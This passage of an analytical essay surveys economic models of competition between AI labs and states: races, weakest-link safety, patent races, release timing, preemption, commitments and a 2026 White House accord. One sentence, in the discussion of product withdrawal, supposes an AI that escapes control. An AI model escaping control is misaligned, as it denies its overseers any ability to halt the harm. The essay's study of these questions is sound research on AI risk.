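When everyone pays for their effort, luck also affects who takes part. Ewerhart and Sun (2024), in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, find that at most one contestant makes any effort when the amount of luck is moderate or high. When there is little luck, according to *The Power of Passivity in the Hirshleifer Contest Under Small Noise* (2025), each contestant either gives up or is prepared to bid almost as much as the prize is worth to the contestant who values it second most. Like the all-pay auction, these contests are a better guide to spending on computing power than to precautions.

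### When the loser's AI is dangerous too

So far in this section, the loser's carelessness has mattered only because it puts pressure on the winner. But a lab that comes second may also have a powerful AI, and may run dangerous tests before the race ends. Emery and colleagues think γ would be close to 1 if one lab suddenly discovered the decisive algorithm while its rivals had only weak systems. If progress is gradual, the losers' systems will be nearly as capable as the winner's, and γ will be closer to 0.5.

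For two equal labs, the equilibrium becomes

s* = 2 × [γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e)]/(e m).

In the worked example, this is 2γ/m. If only the winner's safety counts, both labs choose 0.5, as before. If the average of both labs' safety counts, both choose 0.25, and the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 75 per cent.

The reason is free riding. When a lab wins, an extra unit of its own safety now makes the outcome only half a unit safer. The other half of the benefit comes when its rival wins, and at an enmity of 1 the lab doesn't value a rival's safe victory. The extra safety still slows the lab down as much as before. At lower enmity, the lab also values a safe outcome when its rival wins, so free riding is weaker.

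Free riding also changes how labs respond to each other. When only the winner's safety counted, a lab near the equilibrium responded to a small increase in its rival's safety with an increase about half as large, but when the average counts, it does not respond at all. A more careful rival is slower, which lets the lab be more careful too, but the rival's care also makes the lab's own less necessary, and near 0.25 the two effects cancel out. If the rival's safety drops to 0, the lab raises its own to 0.32.

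When capabilities differ, the loser is usually the weaker lab, and weaker labs tend to take fewer precautions. Counting the loser's safety therefore raises the risk even before any lab changes its behaviour. Emery-Xu and colleagues simulate races with m at 5 and at 10, and find that risk rises steadily as γ falls from 1 to 0.5, regardless of what the labs know. They also find that enmity does more harm when a high m is combined with a low γ. They conclude that regulation may have to cover the laggards as well as the likely winner.

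### When only the least careful lab counts

If overall safety is the average of the labs' safety levels, one lab's care can make up for another's carelessness. Carbon emissions work roughly this way, since a tonne saved anywhere helps equally, but a dyke protects only as well as its lowest point. In 1983 Hirshleifer called protection like the dyke's a weakest-link public good. AI safety would be a weakest-link good too if one careless lab could cause a global disaster however careful the others were.

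Suppose the outcome in the worked example depends only on the lower of the two safety levels, whoever wins. A lab's best response to a rival at 0.3 is then to match it. Going higher would slow the lab down without making anyone safer, and going lower would add danger that outweighs the gain in speed, as any cut below 0.5 does. The same argument works for every level up to 0.5, so every common level from 0 to 0.5 is an equilibrium. Above 0.5, a lab gains by going lower than its rival. For example, its best response to a rival at 0.8 is 0.67.

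| What makes the outcome safe | Equilibrium safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| The winner's safety | 0.5 | 50% |
| The average of both | 0.25 | 75% |
| The lower of the two | Any common level from 0 to 0.5 | 50% to 100% |

Both labs would prefer the top of the range, since each expects a payoff of 0.25 at a safety level of 0.5 and only 0.05 at 0.1. But neither can raise its payoff by changing its own safety alone, so each may stay at 0.1 because it expects the other to. This resembles a stag hunt with a range of equilibria instead of two, and it arises even though the labs can choose any level of safety. The single equilibrium in the original example depended on the assumption that only the winner's safety counts.

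Reducing enmity also has a different effect here. The top of the range is

2(2 − e)/(e m),

or 1 if that is lower. In the worked example, full safety becomes an equilibrium once enmity falls to two-thirds. Every lower level remains one too. When only the winner's safety counted, an enmity of 0.5 guaranteed full safety, but with a weakest link it only makes full safety possible, and the labs still need some reason to expect it of each other.

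In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) tested whether people find the best equilibrium in a game of this kind. Groups of 14 to 16 people each chose an effort from 1 to 7. Each person earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents for every unit of the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents for every unit of their own. Any of the seven levels is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it. If everyone chose 7, they earned $1.30 each, and if everyone chose 1, they earned 70 cents each. A person who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned only 10 cents.

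In the first round, 31 per cent of people chose 7 and almost nobody chose 1. By the tenth round, 72 per cent chose 1. They knew the rules and the payoffs, and Crawford (1997) points out in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* that they were uncertain only about what the others would do. One cautious person was enough to make high effort a mistake for everyone else, and a group of 15 is likely to include one. When Van Huyck and colleagues had the same two people play together repeatedly, most pairs reached 7.

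Having few frontier labs is therefore an advantage if safety depends on the least careful lab. But people in the experiment who chose a lower effort than the rest of their group only saved 10 cents a unit, whereas a lab that is less careful than its rivals also becomes more likely to win.

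## What do patent-race and market models say about more competitors?

So far, the number of labs has mattered because a lab with many rivals wins less often and a large group is more likely to include a careless member. Since the 1970s, economists have used models of patent races to study how the number of rivals affects the pace of research. In these models, firms spend money on research, and the first to make a discovery gets the whole reward. Several recent models of AI companies build on this work but reach different conclusions about whether competition makes AI less safe.

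### Spending more to discover sooner

In the simplest patent race, spending buys a chance of discovery. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, studied firms that each spend x a year for as long as the race lasts. This gives a firm a discovery rate of h, meaning that in any short period it makes the discovery with probability h times the length of the period. If V is the prize, a is the combined discovery rate of the firm's rivals and r is the rate at which it discounts future money, the firm's expected profit, apart from fixed costs, is

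Π = (V h − x)/(a + h + r).

The numerator is what the firm earns on average per year of racing. Dividing by the denominator accounts for the length of the race, which is shorter when any firm's discovery rate is higher.

Suppose the firm spends one more dollar a year, which raises its discovery rate by h′. Making the discovery gives it V, but also ends a race that was worth Π to it. The extra dollar is therefore worth spending until

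h′ × (V − Π) = 1.

More rivals reduce Π because each firm is less likely to win. Each firm then has less to lose from ending the race, so it spends more.

For example, suppose the prize is $90 billion, there is no discounting, and a firm spending x billion dollars a year has a discovery rate of √x/10. With two firms, the condition implies that each spends $9 billion a year, and the discovery takes 20 months on average. With five firms, each spends $16 billion a year, and the average wait falls to six months.

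Lee and Wilde revised a model that Glenn Loury published in 1979, in which a firm pays for its research once, at the start. If the firms in the example pay this way, each spends less when it has more rivals, $11.25 billion with two firms and $7.2 billion with five. But the five firms still have a higher combined discovery rate, so the wait falls from 18 months to nine. The two models differ on how each firm responds to more rivals, but in both examples the discovery comes sooner. In 1980, Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz also studied the link between market structure and the speed of research.

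The version with a single payment is also a contest of the kind described in the last section. Without discounting, a firm's probability of winning is its discovery rate divided by the total for all firms. That rate depends on the square root of spending, so this is the ratio rule with a decisiveness of 0.5. *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games* (Baye and Hoppe, 2003) proved that under certain conditions a patent race and a contest for a political favour are the same game. The players have the same choices and payoffs, so any result about one also holds for the other. If those conditions hold, research on lobbying can help predict how much AI companies will spend.

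### Small leads and risky research

In these early models, no firm can build a lead, because its chance of making the discovery at any moment depends on its current spending and not on what it has already learned. Doraszelski (2003) calls such models memoryless and points out that knowledge has no strategic value in them. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, let past research affect a firm's chances and found that a follower gives up unless it has some way to jump ahead, even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's.

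Suppose each step of research costs 1 and takes a month, and the prize is 10. The leader needs four more steps, and its rival needs five. If both keep going, the leader wins and the rival has spent 4 for nothing. The rival therefore drops out, and the leader can finish at its own pace. If the rival could pay extra to take two steps in a month, it might stay in, and the leader would have to hurry. In papers from 1985 and 1987, Christopher Harris and John Vickers also found that trailing firms become discouraged when competitors can see and respond to each other's progress.

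The number of labs can therefore be a misleading measure of competitive pressure. Five labs may put less pressure on one another than two would if one of the five has a clear lead and the others have given up. But a laggard gives up only if coming second is worth little and staying in the race is expensive. An AI lab that earns money from customers while it is behind has a reason to continue.

A laggard can also respond by choosing riskier research. Suppose the leader will reach a score of 60, while its rival can use a dependable method that always gives 50 or a risky one that gives 0 or 100 with equal probability. Both methods average 50, but only the risky one can win, and it does so half the time. Luís Cabral showed in 2003 that leaders tend to choose dependable research and laggards risky research. With Axel Anderson, he later found conditions under which both choose risky research when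 the race is close. Dasgupta and Eric Maskin argued in 1987 that competition leads firms to choose projects that are riskier and more alike than would be best for society.

In all this work, "risky" research may produce nothing, but it does not endanger anyone. A firm can lose at most its own money, and if rivalry speeds up a discovery, customers usually benefit. When a discovery can cause a disaster that hits every firm, the extra speed may do harm, and a firm can suffer from a race it never entered.

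### Dividing resources between speed and safety

The model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, adds such a disaster. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts the pool towards speed, which raises the risk and brings artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner.

The race below, an original example with simpler equations than a full model of the industry would need, shows how this can happen. Each lab puts a share s of its resources into safety and the rest into speed. A lab's chance of winning is proportional to the resources it puts into speed, and if it wins, its AI is safe with probability s. A safe win gives the winner a payoff of 1 and the others 0, while a disaster gives every lab a payoff of −C.

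Suppose n labs have the same resources and choose the same s, and one of them moves a small share, d, from safety to speed. Its chance of winning rises by

d × (n − 1)/[n² × (1 − s)].

Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth s, since a disaster is equally likely either way. But disaster also becomes more likely in the 1/n of races that the lab would have won anyway, at a cost of d × (1 + C)/n. If the labs don't discount the future, the gain and the cost are equal when

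(n − 1) × s = n × (1 + C) × (1 − s).

With C at 1, two labs choose a safety level of 0.80, and five choose 0.71.

If labs do discount the future, they also care about when AGI arrives. With a discount rate of r and resources of R for each lab, the equilibrium condition becomes

(n − 1) × s − n × (1 + C) × (1 − s) + (r/R) × [1/(1 − s) − 2(1 + C)] = 0.

The table uses this condition, with C at 1 and a discount rate of 10 per cent a year. The industry's total resources are the same in every row, enough to reach AGI in a year on average if all of them went into speed. The last column gives AGI's expected value to a lab before it knows who will win.

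| Labs | Chance of disaster | Average wait for AGI | Value of AGI to each lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 6.9 years | 0.71 |
| 2 | 22% | 4.5 years | 0.17 |
| 3 | 25% | 4.0 years | 0 |
| 5 | 27% | 3.7 years | −0.13 |

With five labs, all of them would be better off if nobody ever built AGI, yet they still race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a critical number of firms of this kind. Below it, firms expect to gain from AGI, and above it, they race for something with a negative expected value. In the illustration, the critical number is

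2 + 1/C,

whatever the discount rate. It is 6 if a disaster is a quarter as bad as a safe win is good, and 3 if the two are equal. If a disaster is ten times as bad, three labs are already too many.

Labs stay in such a race because dropping out would not protect them. If one of the five labs left and the others carried on as before, it would still face a 27 per cent chance of disaster, with no chance of winning. Wioletta Dziuda, who developed the model with two others, told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that firms outside the market suffer from a catastrophe too, so "they may as well participate". This may help explain why some company leaders warn about AI while spending billions on it. Her colleague Ethan Bueno de Mesquita added that firms may favour industry-wide rules out of self-interest, because common limits relieve the pressure to keep up.

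Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but makes it safer if the number of firms is below the critical number and more dangerous if it is above. In the illustration, multiplying every lab's resources by ten reduces the chance of disaster from 22 to 20 per cent when there are two labs, and raises it from 27 to 28 per cent when there are five. With three labs, the chance stays the same.

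The effect of more resources depends on whether labs want AGI sooner or later. With two labs, each expects to gain from AGI, so it gives up some safety to get it sooner. More resources shorten the wait anyway, so the labs can take more care. With five labs, each expects to lose from AGI, so it holds back a little to delay it. More resources shorten any delay, which gives the labs less reason to hold back.

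A limit on computing power could therefore make a race between two labs more dangerous. UChicago Harris reports that the researchers instead suggest limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. They also see merit in a cautious public AI project, which could encourage private firms to be more careful, just as one firm's credible promise of restraint could.

In the illustration, resources have a small effect compared with adding a second lab, which raises the chance of disaster from 14 to 22 per cent. The effect of resources also rests on the assumption that risk depends on the share of resources spent on safety, so that a lab twice as fast needs twice as much safety work. If a fixed amount of safety work were enough for any AI, extra resources would be more likely to help.

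### When two rivals are the worst number

Polborn, one of the same three authors, had reached a different conclusion about the number of competitors a year earlier in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). In that model, a single developer is safe, two competitors create the danger, and further competitors can reduce it.

Each lab chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, which helps the lab win customers or wars according to the ratio rule. But if any lab loosens its restrictions beyond an unknown limit, everyone suffers a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe depends only on the least restrained lab, so all labs choose the same level of restriction in a pure-strategy equilibrium, as in the weakest-link race of the last section.

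This holds even if the labs value winning very differently. Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, wrote that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to run any risk of ending mankind. A lab that nearly shared this view would still loosen its restrictions to match a reckless rival, because the rival has already created the risk. The lab that values winning most therefore determines how far all the labs loosen their restrictions.

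Let v be the value of winning to that lab, measured against a catastrophe that costs 1, and let m again be decisiveness. At a common level of restriction, no lab gains by loosening slightly more if

m × v × (n − 1)/[n × (n + v)] ≤ ε.

The elasticity ε is the percentage by which the chance of survival falls when technology becomes 1 per cent more powerful. If the left side is larger, someone develops more powerful technology.

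For example, let decisiveness be 2 and v be 0.5. Suppose technology with a power of 1 is completely safe, and each additional unit of power adds 10 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. In the safest equilibrium, that chance is 8 per cent with two labs, 4 per cent with five and zero with ten. There are also more reckless equilibria, including one in which nobody has any restrictions.

In Polborn's model, unlike in the earlier race model, a careless lab can cause a catastrophe whether it wins or loses. Adding rivals reduces what a lab gains by being slightly more powerful, but most of the added risk of catastrophe from carelessness remains.

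Two labs is the most dangerous number only if labs value winning less than avoiding a catastrophe. When v is above 1, three labs are more dangerous than two, and when v is 8, four is the most dangerous number. The comparison also assumes that new labs are no keener to win than the labs already racing. If a third lab joined the two in the example and valued winning at 2 instead of 0.5, the chance of catastrophe would rise from 8 to at least 28 per cent. The result is therefore weak support for encouraging new labs.

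### When safety attracts customers

In all the race models so far, safety slows a lab down or weakens its product. Preventing everyday faults may have the opposite effect. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of travel agencies that use an AI chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so training it to avoid such mistakes saves the agency money.

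One company provides the AI model in this market, and several downstream firms build products on it. The provider first decides how much safety training to do. It then negotiates a fee with each firm, the firms add their own safety training, and finally they compete for customers. More training makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns.

Tsoy finds that downstream firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. The firm gains those customers, but the industry as a whole does not. The provider, by contrast, may invest too little, because its training benefits every firm but it receives only part of that benefit through the fees it negotiates.

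However, more competitors can mean less safety training at each firm, even when the firms exceed the level best for their joint profit by a wider margin. Suppose the firms' products are moderately similar, with a substitutability of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that doubling safety training halves the cost of accidents. According to Tsoy's formulas, two firms reach a safety level 15 per cent above the one that is best for their joint profit, and five firms exceed theirs by 53 per cent. Yet each of the five has about 17 per cent less safety training than each of the two, because each firm sells less when there are more competitors, so avoiding accidents saves it less money. If there are enough firms, the provider may make up the difference, because it can collect fees for the same training from all of them.

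Firms can invest more than is best for the industry's profit without investing too much overall, because customers benefit from cheaper products. When customers' gains are counted too, the firms in this example overinvest only if there are at least eight of them. That comparison leaves out the harm that accidents do to customers.

These results depend on who is harmed by an accident. In this model, the firm that causes the accident loses money, and its rivals may gain. A disaster that hits everyone gives no firm such an advantage, and Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks from the model. Competition could therefore improve how chatbots behave with customers while making labs less careful about catastrophes.

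### Releasing too early or waiting too long

Competition can also affect when firms release a product whose safety they are unsure of. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two firms that can each release an AI product now or test it privately and decide later. Releasing the product reveals whether it is safe. If it isn't, the firm withdraws it and pays for part of the harm. A firm that releases a safe product first keeps more than half of the market when its rival follows.

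Suppose each product is unsafe with probability 0.1, independently of the other. A firm that has the whole market for one period gains 1 if its product is safe and loses 10 if it is unsafe. If both firms are in the market in the first period, each gains or loses half as much in that period. Private tests are perfect, and both periods count equally. The table gives a firm's expected payoff.

| Share kept by a first mover | Both wait | Release alone | Wait alone | Both release | Game |
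|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.495 | 0.557 | 0.333 | 0.445 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 60% | 0.495 | 0.476 | 0.414 | 0.445 | Stag hunt |

Releasing now brings an expected loss in the first period, and the firms would learn nothing from it that they couldn't learn from a test, so both would do better to wait. But if a first mover keeps 70 per cent of the market, each firm releases early whatever the other does. If it keeps 60 per cent, a firm releases early only if it expects its rival to. Choi and colleagues describe the second case as a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out.

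The opposite problem arises when tests are poor and the two products have similar faults. Each firm can then learn much of what it needs to know from the other's release. Suppose the products are always both safe or both unsafe, and the first mover keeps only 52 per cent of the market. If its rival releases now, a firm expects a payoff of 0.40 from doing the same and 0.43 from waiting to see what happens. Each firm would like the other to go first. Choi and colleagues find that one or both may therefore wait even when an early release by both would maximise their joint profit.

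Similar faults can also make early release more likely. If both products are likely to be safe together, a first mover is more likely to face a rival in the second period, which makes its larger market share worth more. Choi and colleagues find that, for a given first-mover advantage, raising the chance that a product is unsafe shifts firms from releasing too early to waiting too long. At still higher risks, neither firm would release early even if they acted together.

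The two firms can learn from a release only because they survive it. Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product and that the harm then stops. This assumption fits a chatbot or a self-driving car better than an AI that escapes control. They also compare two competing firms only with the same two acting together, so their results don't show what effect a third or fourth firm would have.

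Liability can help with harms that firms survive. If an unsafe product causes society a loss of D, and a safe one gives consumers B for every dollar of profit, a single firm has the right incentives when it pays D/(1 + B) for the harm. For example, if the loss is $90 billion and consumers gain twice as much as the firm, the firm should pay $30 billion. Full liability would make it too cautious, because it would bear all the harm but receive only a third of the benefit. Competing firms may still release too early under the D/(1 + B) rule, since each also wants to be first.

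### When the size of the disaster cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the bleakest conclusion about the choice of when to move. Two states are close to having AGI, and each decides whether to deploy it before the other does. Deployment costs I. With probability q, the AGI is safe and worth V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise, both states lose D. Their payoffs are:

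- Leader: (1 − S) × q × V − (1 − q) × D − I
- Follower: S × q × V − (1 − q) × D

The expected loss from a disaster, (1 − q) × D, is the same in both. When a state compares leading with following, the loss cancels out, and leading is better whenever

V > I/[(1 − 2S) × q].

Suppose the winner takes everything, deployment costs 10, and the AGI is safe with probability 0.8. Each state then prefers to lead if AGI is worth more than 12.5. If a disaster would cost 500, deployment has a positive expected value only when AGI is worth more than 137.5. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where states deploy even though they expect a net loss. Doubling the cost of a disaster to 1,000 extends the region to 262.5 without discouraging states from deploying.

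A state has an even stronger incentive to deploy first if it thinks it is more careful than its rival, and both states could think so. If a state estimates its own chance of success at 0.85 and its rival's at 0.8, deploying first reduces its expected loss by 0.05 × 500, or 25. Since deployment costs only 10, the state would deploy even an AGI with no economic value, just to keep its rival from deploying one.

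The cancellation depends on Tan's assumption that if a state holds back, its rival deploys instead at the same level of risk. In the essay on the prisoner's dilemma, the other side may pause too, and then a worse disaster does make restraint more attractive. Tan argues that once a race is under way, a state should expect its rival to keep accelerating, but this assumption rules out mutual restraint from the start. In *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, the danger ends when both firms stop. Fudenberg and Koh show that if each firm knows the other is rational and sees immediately when it stops, neither pushes the technology beyond the point where a firm would stop if its rival's progress were frozen.

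Sharing the prize works even under Tan's assumptions, because it reduces the advantage of leading. In the example with a disaster cost of 500, the suicide region disappears if the follower receives about 48 per cent of the value of a safe AGI. The leader would have to honour this nearly equal split after winning.

The states in this model also can't choose how careful to be when they deploy. In the race between five labs, each lab chooses its own safety level, and the labs choose more safety when a disaster would be worse, even though the prize they are racing for has negative value. Without discounting, tripling the harm from a disaster, from 1 to 3, raises their safety level from 0.71 to 0.83, and no lab leaves the race.

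## Would cheaper safety, or one lab's restraint, make the race safer?

A lab that stays in a race can still be more careful than its rivals. How much this helps depends on how much more careful the rivals become in response, and in a cooperate-or-defect model they can only match the lab's caution fully or not at all.

### When one lab binds itself

In the worked example, two equal labs settle at a safety level of 0.5, each expects a payoff of 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If one lab makes a binding commitment to full safety before the other chooses, the other's best response rises from 0.5 to 0.80. The committed lab wins only 31 per cent of the time, but it never causes a disaster when it wins, so its expected payoff rises to 0.31. The chance of disaster falls to about 14 per cent.

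Most of the benefit comes from the rival's response. If the rival kept its safety level at 0.5, the committed lab's expected payoff would be only 0.12, less than before, and the chance of disaster would still be 44 per cent. Safety levels are strategic complements here, so the rival becomes more careful when the committed lab does. Against a slow opponent, the rival is likely to win anyway, so it has more to lose from a disaster of its own making and less to gain from extra speed.

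The rival also gains more than the lab that commits, since its payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.55. If both labs committed to full safety, each would get 0.5. Each lab would therefore prefer the other to commit, but would rather commit alone than have neither do so. This is a snowdrift game, and each lab may wait for the other to commit first.

A two-choice model leads to the opposite advice. In the prisoner's dilemma where the labs can choose only 0.8 or 1, a lab that commits to full safety lowers its own payoff from 0.40 to 0.31, because its rival stays at 0.8. The committed lab ends up in the same position in both models, facing a rival at about 0.8. But without the commitment, labs with a free choice would have gone down to 0.5, which the two-choice model rules out.

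A commitment works only if the rival sees and believes it. Once the rival has chosen 0.80, the committed lab would do better to drop to 0.67, which would raise its payoff from 0.31 to 0.42. A rival that expected this would not go up to 0.80, and the same reasoning would take both labs back to 0.5. So the lab needs something that stops it from changing its mind, such as a law or a contract with a large penalty. Giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, as Anthropic has pledged to do, lets others check what a lab is doing but does not bind it.

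A lab that commits to full safety does not always gain from it. If the outcome depends on the average of the two labs' safety levels, both start at 0.25. If one lab then commits to full safety, its rival raises its level to 0.58, and the chance of disaster falls from 75 to about 21 per cent. The rival gets all the benefit, and the committed lab's payoff stays at exactly 0.125.

If the outcome depends on the less careful lab, both labs may stay at a safety level as low as 0.1 because neither trusts the other to be more careful. A commitment can solve this problem. If one lab can bind itself to 0.5 first, the other's best response is to match it, and each gets a payoff of 0.25 instead of 0.05.

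### Three labs in a takeoff

Unlike the worked example, Gan's model includes time. It covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose what share of their computing power to use for capability research, and keep to that share throughout. Each also uses a fixed 5 per cent for safety research. Computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs do, and better AI makes research faster. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months, and AI covers the second half of the capability scale in the last three.

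At any moment, the hazard of a catastrophe is

(h + k × speed) × exp(−S).

Here h is the danger of using a model at the current capability, and k × speed is the danger of training a stronger one. S is the stock of safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the hazard at every later stage by about 64%. If a lab slows its capability research, it reaches each stage with more safety knowledge but spends longer at that stage. In the baseline, the added knowledge lowers the risk more than the extra time raises it, so delay makes development safer.

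Gan calls the reduction in total hazard from one more month of delay the "value of a month". A lab slows down until this value falls to a certain hurdle. Under a common rule, which sets the research share that is best for the labs jointly, the hurdle is the monthly discount rate r, or 0.25 per cent. The hurdle for a racing lab is

n × r + m × (n − 1) × z.

Here n is the number of labs, z is the share of the industry's final value that goes to whoever wins commercial leadership, and m is the decisiveness per month of head start.

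The racing hurdle is higher for two reasons. First, a catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's stake, but each lab counts only the danger to its own. Gan calls this the hazard externality, and it turns r into n × r. Second, a lab that arrives earlier takes some of its rivals' chances of winning the prize, which adds another term to the hurdle. In the baseline, the prize is half of the industry's value and m is 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. The racing hurdle is then about 8.3 per cent a month, 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

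The table shows what happens when the labs race, when one of the two forces disappears, and when both disappear. The 37-month figure is calculated from Gan's formulas.

| Regime | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each lab counts the danger to all | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
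| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule cuts the research share to about one eight-hundredth of its level in the race, but the takeoff lasts only about four times as long because computing power grows almost 3,000-fold in 69 months. Few governments would wait that long. If the rule can delay arrival by no more than 12 months, the best research share is 7.7 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe is 47 per cent.

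The share of the danger that comes from the contest depends on whether the contest or the hazard externality is removed first. Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75 to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing the hazard externality first cuts the risk to 33 per cent, and removing the contest afterwards closes the remaining 39 per cent of the gap. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts a third of the danger will take three times as much of it for any given gain, including a better chance at the prize. Gan's average over the two orders attributes 65 per cent of the gap to the contest.

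### How far to trust the numbers

Gan presents these numbers as an illustrative scenario, not as estimates. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the decisiveness of the contest, m, to make labs race at an assumed research share of 50 per cent, rather than measuring it. Discounting and the hazard externality total only 0.75 per cent a month, so the contest has to supply the rest of the 8.3 per cent. The calculation shows how strong the contest would need to be to produce such a race, but it is not evidence that the contest is that strong.

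If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the common rule still cuts the risk to about 4 per cent, but the contest accounts for less of the gap, 44 per cent on average over the two orders. If that chance is below about 12 per cent, the calibration fails, because discounting and the hazard externality are enough to push labs past a 50 per cent research share without any contest. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, below that limit, but they do not cover a takeoff at full speed, where the risk should be higher.

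The calibration also fails if the takeoff at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, because no value of m then makes 50 per cent an equilibrium. The danger is concentrated in so few months that each extra month of exposure adds more risk, and delay brings less benefit. Labs still race, however. If m stays at 0.075, labs facing a 12-month takeoff put 95 per cent of their computing power into research, the most they can. The calibration fails as well when the assumed benefit of a 12-month pause is too small, or when more than about 79 per cent of the hazard comes from having models in use rather than from training stronger ones.

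In Gan's baseline, going from two labs to four raises the research share from 11 to 95 per cent and the chance of catastrophe from 53 to 81 per cent. Gan assumes in this baseline that an extra lab adds no danger of its own. If each lab carries a fixed hazard, research shares can fall as labs join, but total risk still rises in all the cases Gan calculates, from one lab to five.

### One lab slows down alone

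Gan also calculates what happens if one of the three labs commits to a lower research share and the other two choose their best responses.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab is restrained | Risk if all three are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

One lab's restraint achieves between 27 and 30 per cent of what the same limit would achieve if it bound every lab, a little less than the lab's one-third share of the industry.

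The rivals' response changes the risk much less here than in the worked example. If they had stayed at 50 per cent while one lab went down to 0.06, the risk would have been 61 per cent by Gan's formulas, so their slowing lowers it by only another four points. In this model, any lab can cause the catastrophe, whether or not it wins the prize, and the two rivals still account for almost all of the hazard.

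Rivals may even speed up when one lab slows a little. They become more likely to win, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe, which encourages them to slow down. But they are also in a closer contest with each other, so extra speed gains them more. Gan shows that they slow down only if the prize is more than n(n − 2) times the value that every surviving lab keeps anyway. With two labs this is always true, which fits the worked example. With three labs the prize has to be more than three times that value, and with four more than eight times. The baseline is exactly on the boundary, so rivals there don't respond to a very small slowdown.

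Restraint also lowers a lab's own expected payoff. Gan's formulas imply that a lab that goes down to 0.06 per cent alone loses about a fifth of that payoff, while each rival's payoff more than doubles. If it goes down to 5 per cent, it loses only about 3 per cent of its payoff. A lab that cared somewhat about the rest of the world might accept the smaller loss, though a careful lab in the worked example needed no such motive.

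A joint pledge would not hold in this model unless something enforced it. At the common rule's research share, a month of delay is worth 0.25 per cent, far below the racing hurdle, so each lab would gain by speeding up. However, the labs choose only once, so they cannot react to a breach.

### Shared findings and the White House Accord

Gan finds that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, labs would slow to the same pace as under a common rule. No lab could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each lab's research would also move the whole industry forward, so the lab would bear all the extra danger its research created. Real publication falls short of this because a delay of a few months gives the publishing lab a temporary lead, labs keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what domestic labs publish. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022)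 propose a narrower exchange, in which a laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document calls for four layers of control at each company: internal controls on its models, a team that checks that those controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. It sets no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei signed but told reporters that it was only "a start". The text leaves open the possibility of later laws.

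Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab remains free to choose its research share and gains as much as before from speeding up. The accord could still lower the risk by making labs do more safety work. If it raised every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 per cent of computing power, racing labs would respond by raising their research share from 50 to 75 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent. The same safety share under a common rule on research would reduce it to about 4 per cent.

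The model probably exaggerates how fast labs would go in response. At 75 per cent research and 25 per cent safety, they have no computing power left for customers. That doesn't matter to labs in the model, because their payoff excludes revenue during the takeoff, but it would matter to a real company. The model also doesn't let audits affect speed. If a bad audit result led a board to delay a new AI, the accord would slow that lab down even if its terms didn't cover speed.

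### When safety costs less

Safety research can also make precautions cheaper. Trager, Stafford and other researchers wrote in 2021 about the trade-off between safety and performance. For instance, a self-driving mode that works only on motorways is safer but less useful than one that also works in cities. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) treats this trade-off as an example of a "safety tax", the extra cost of deploying an AI that shares human values rather than an equivalent one that does not.

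In the worked example, each unit of safety costs one unit of performance. If it costs c units instead, a small increase in safety reduces the chance of winning by c times as much as before, and the equilibrium becomes

s* = 2/(e m c),

with a maximum of 1. Cutting the cost by a fifth, to c = 0.8, raises safety from 0.5 to 0.625. Halving it is enough for full safety. In both cases the labs give up the same 0.5 units of performance as before and simply get more safety in return. Only when c falls below 0.5, and they are already fully safe, do they use any of the saving to go faster.

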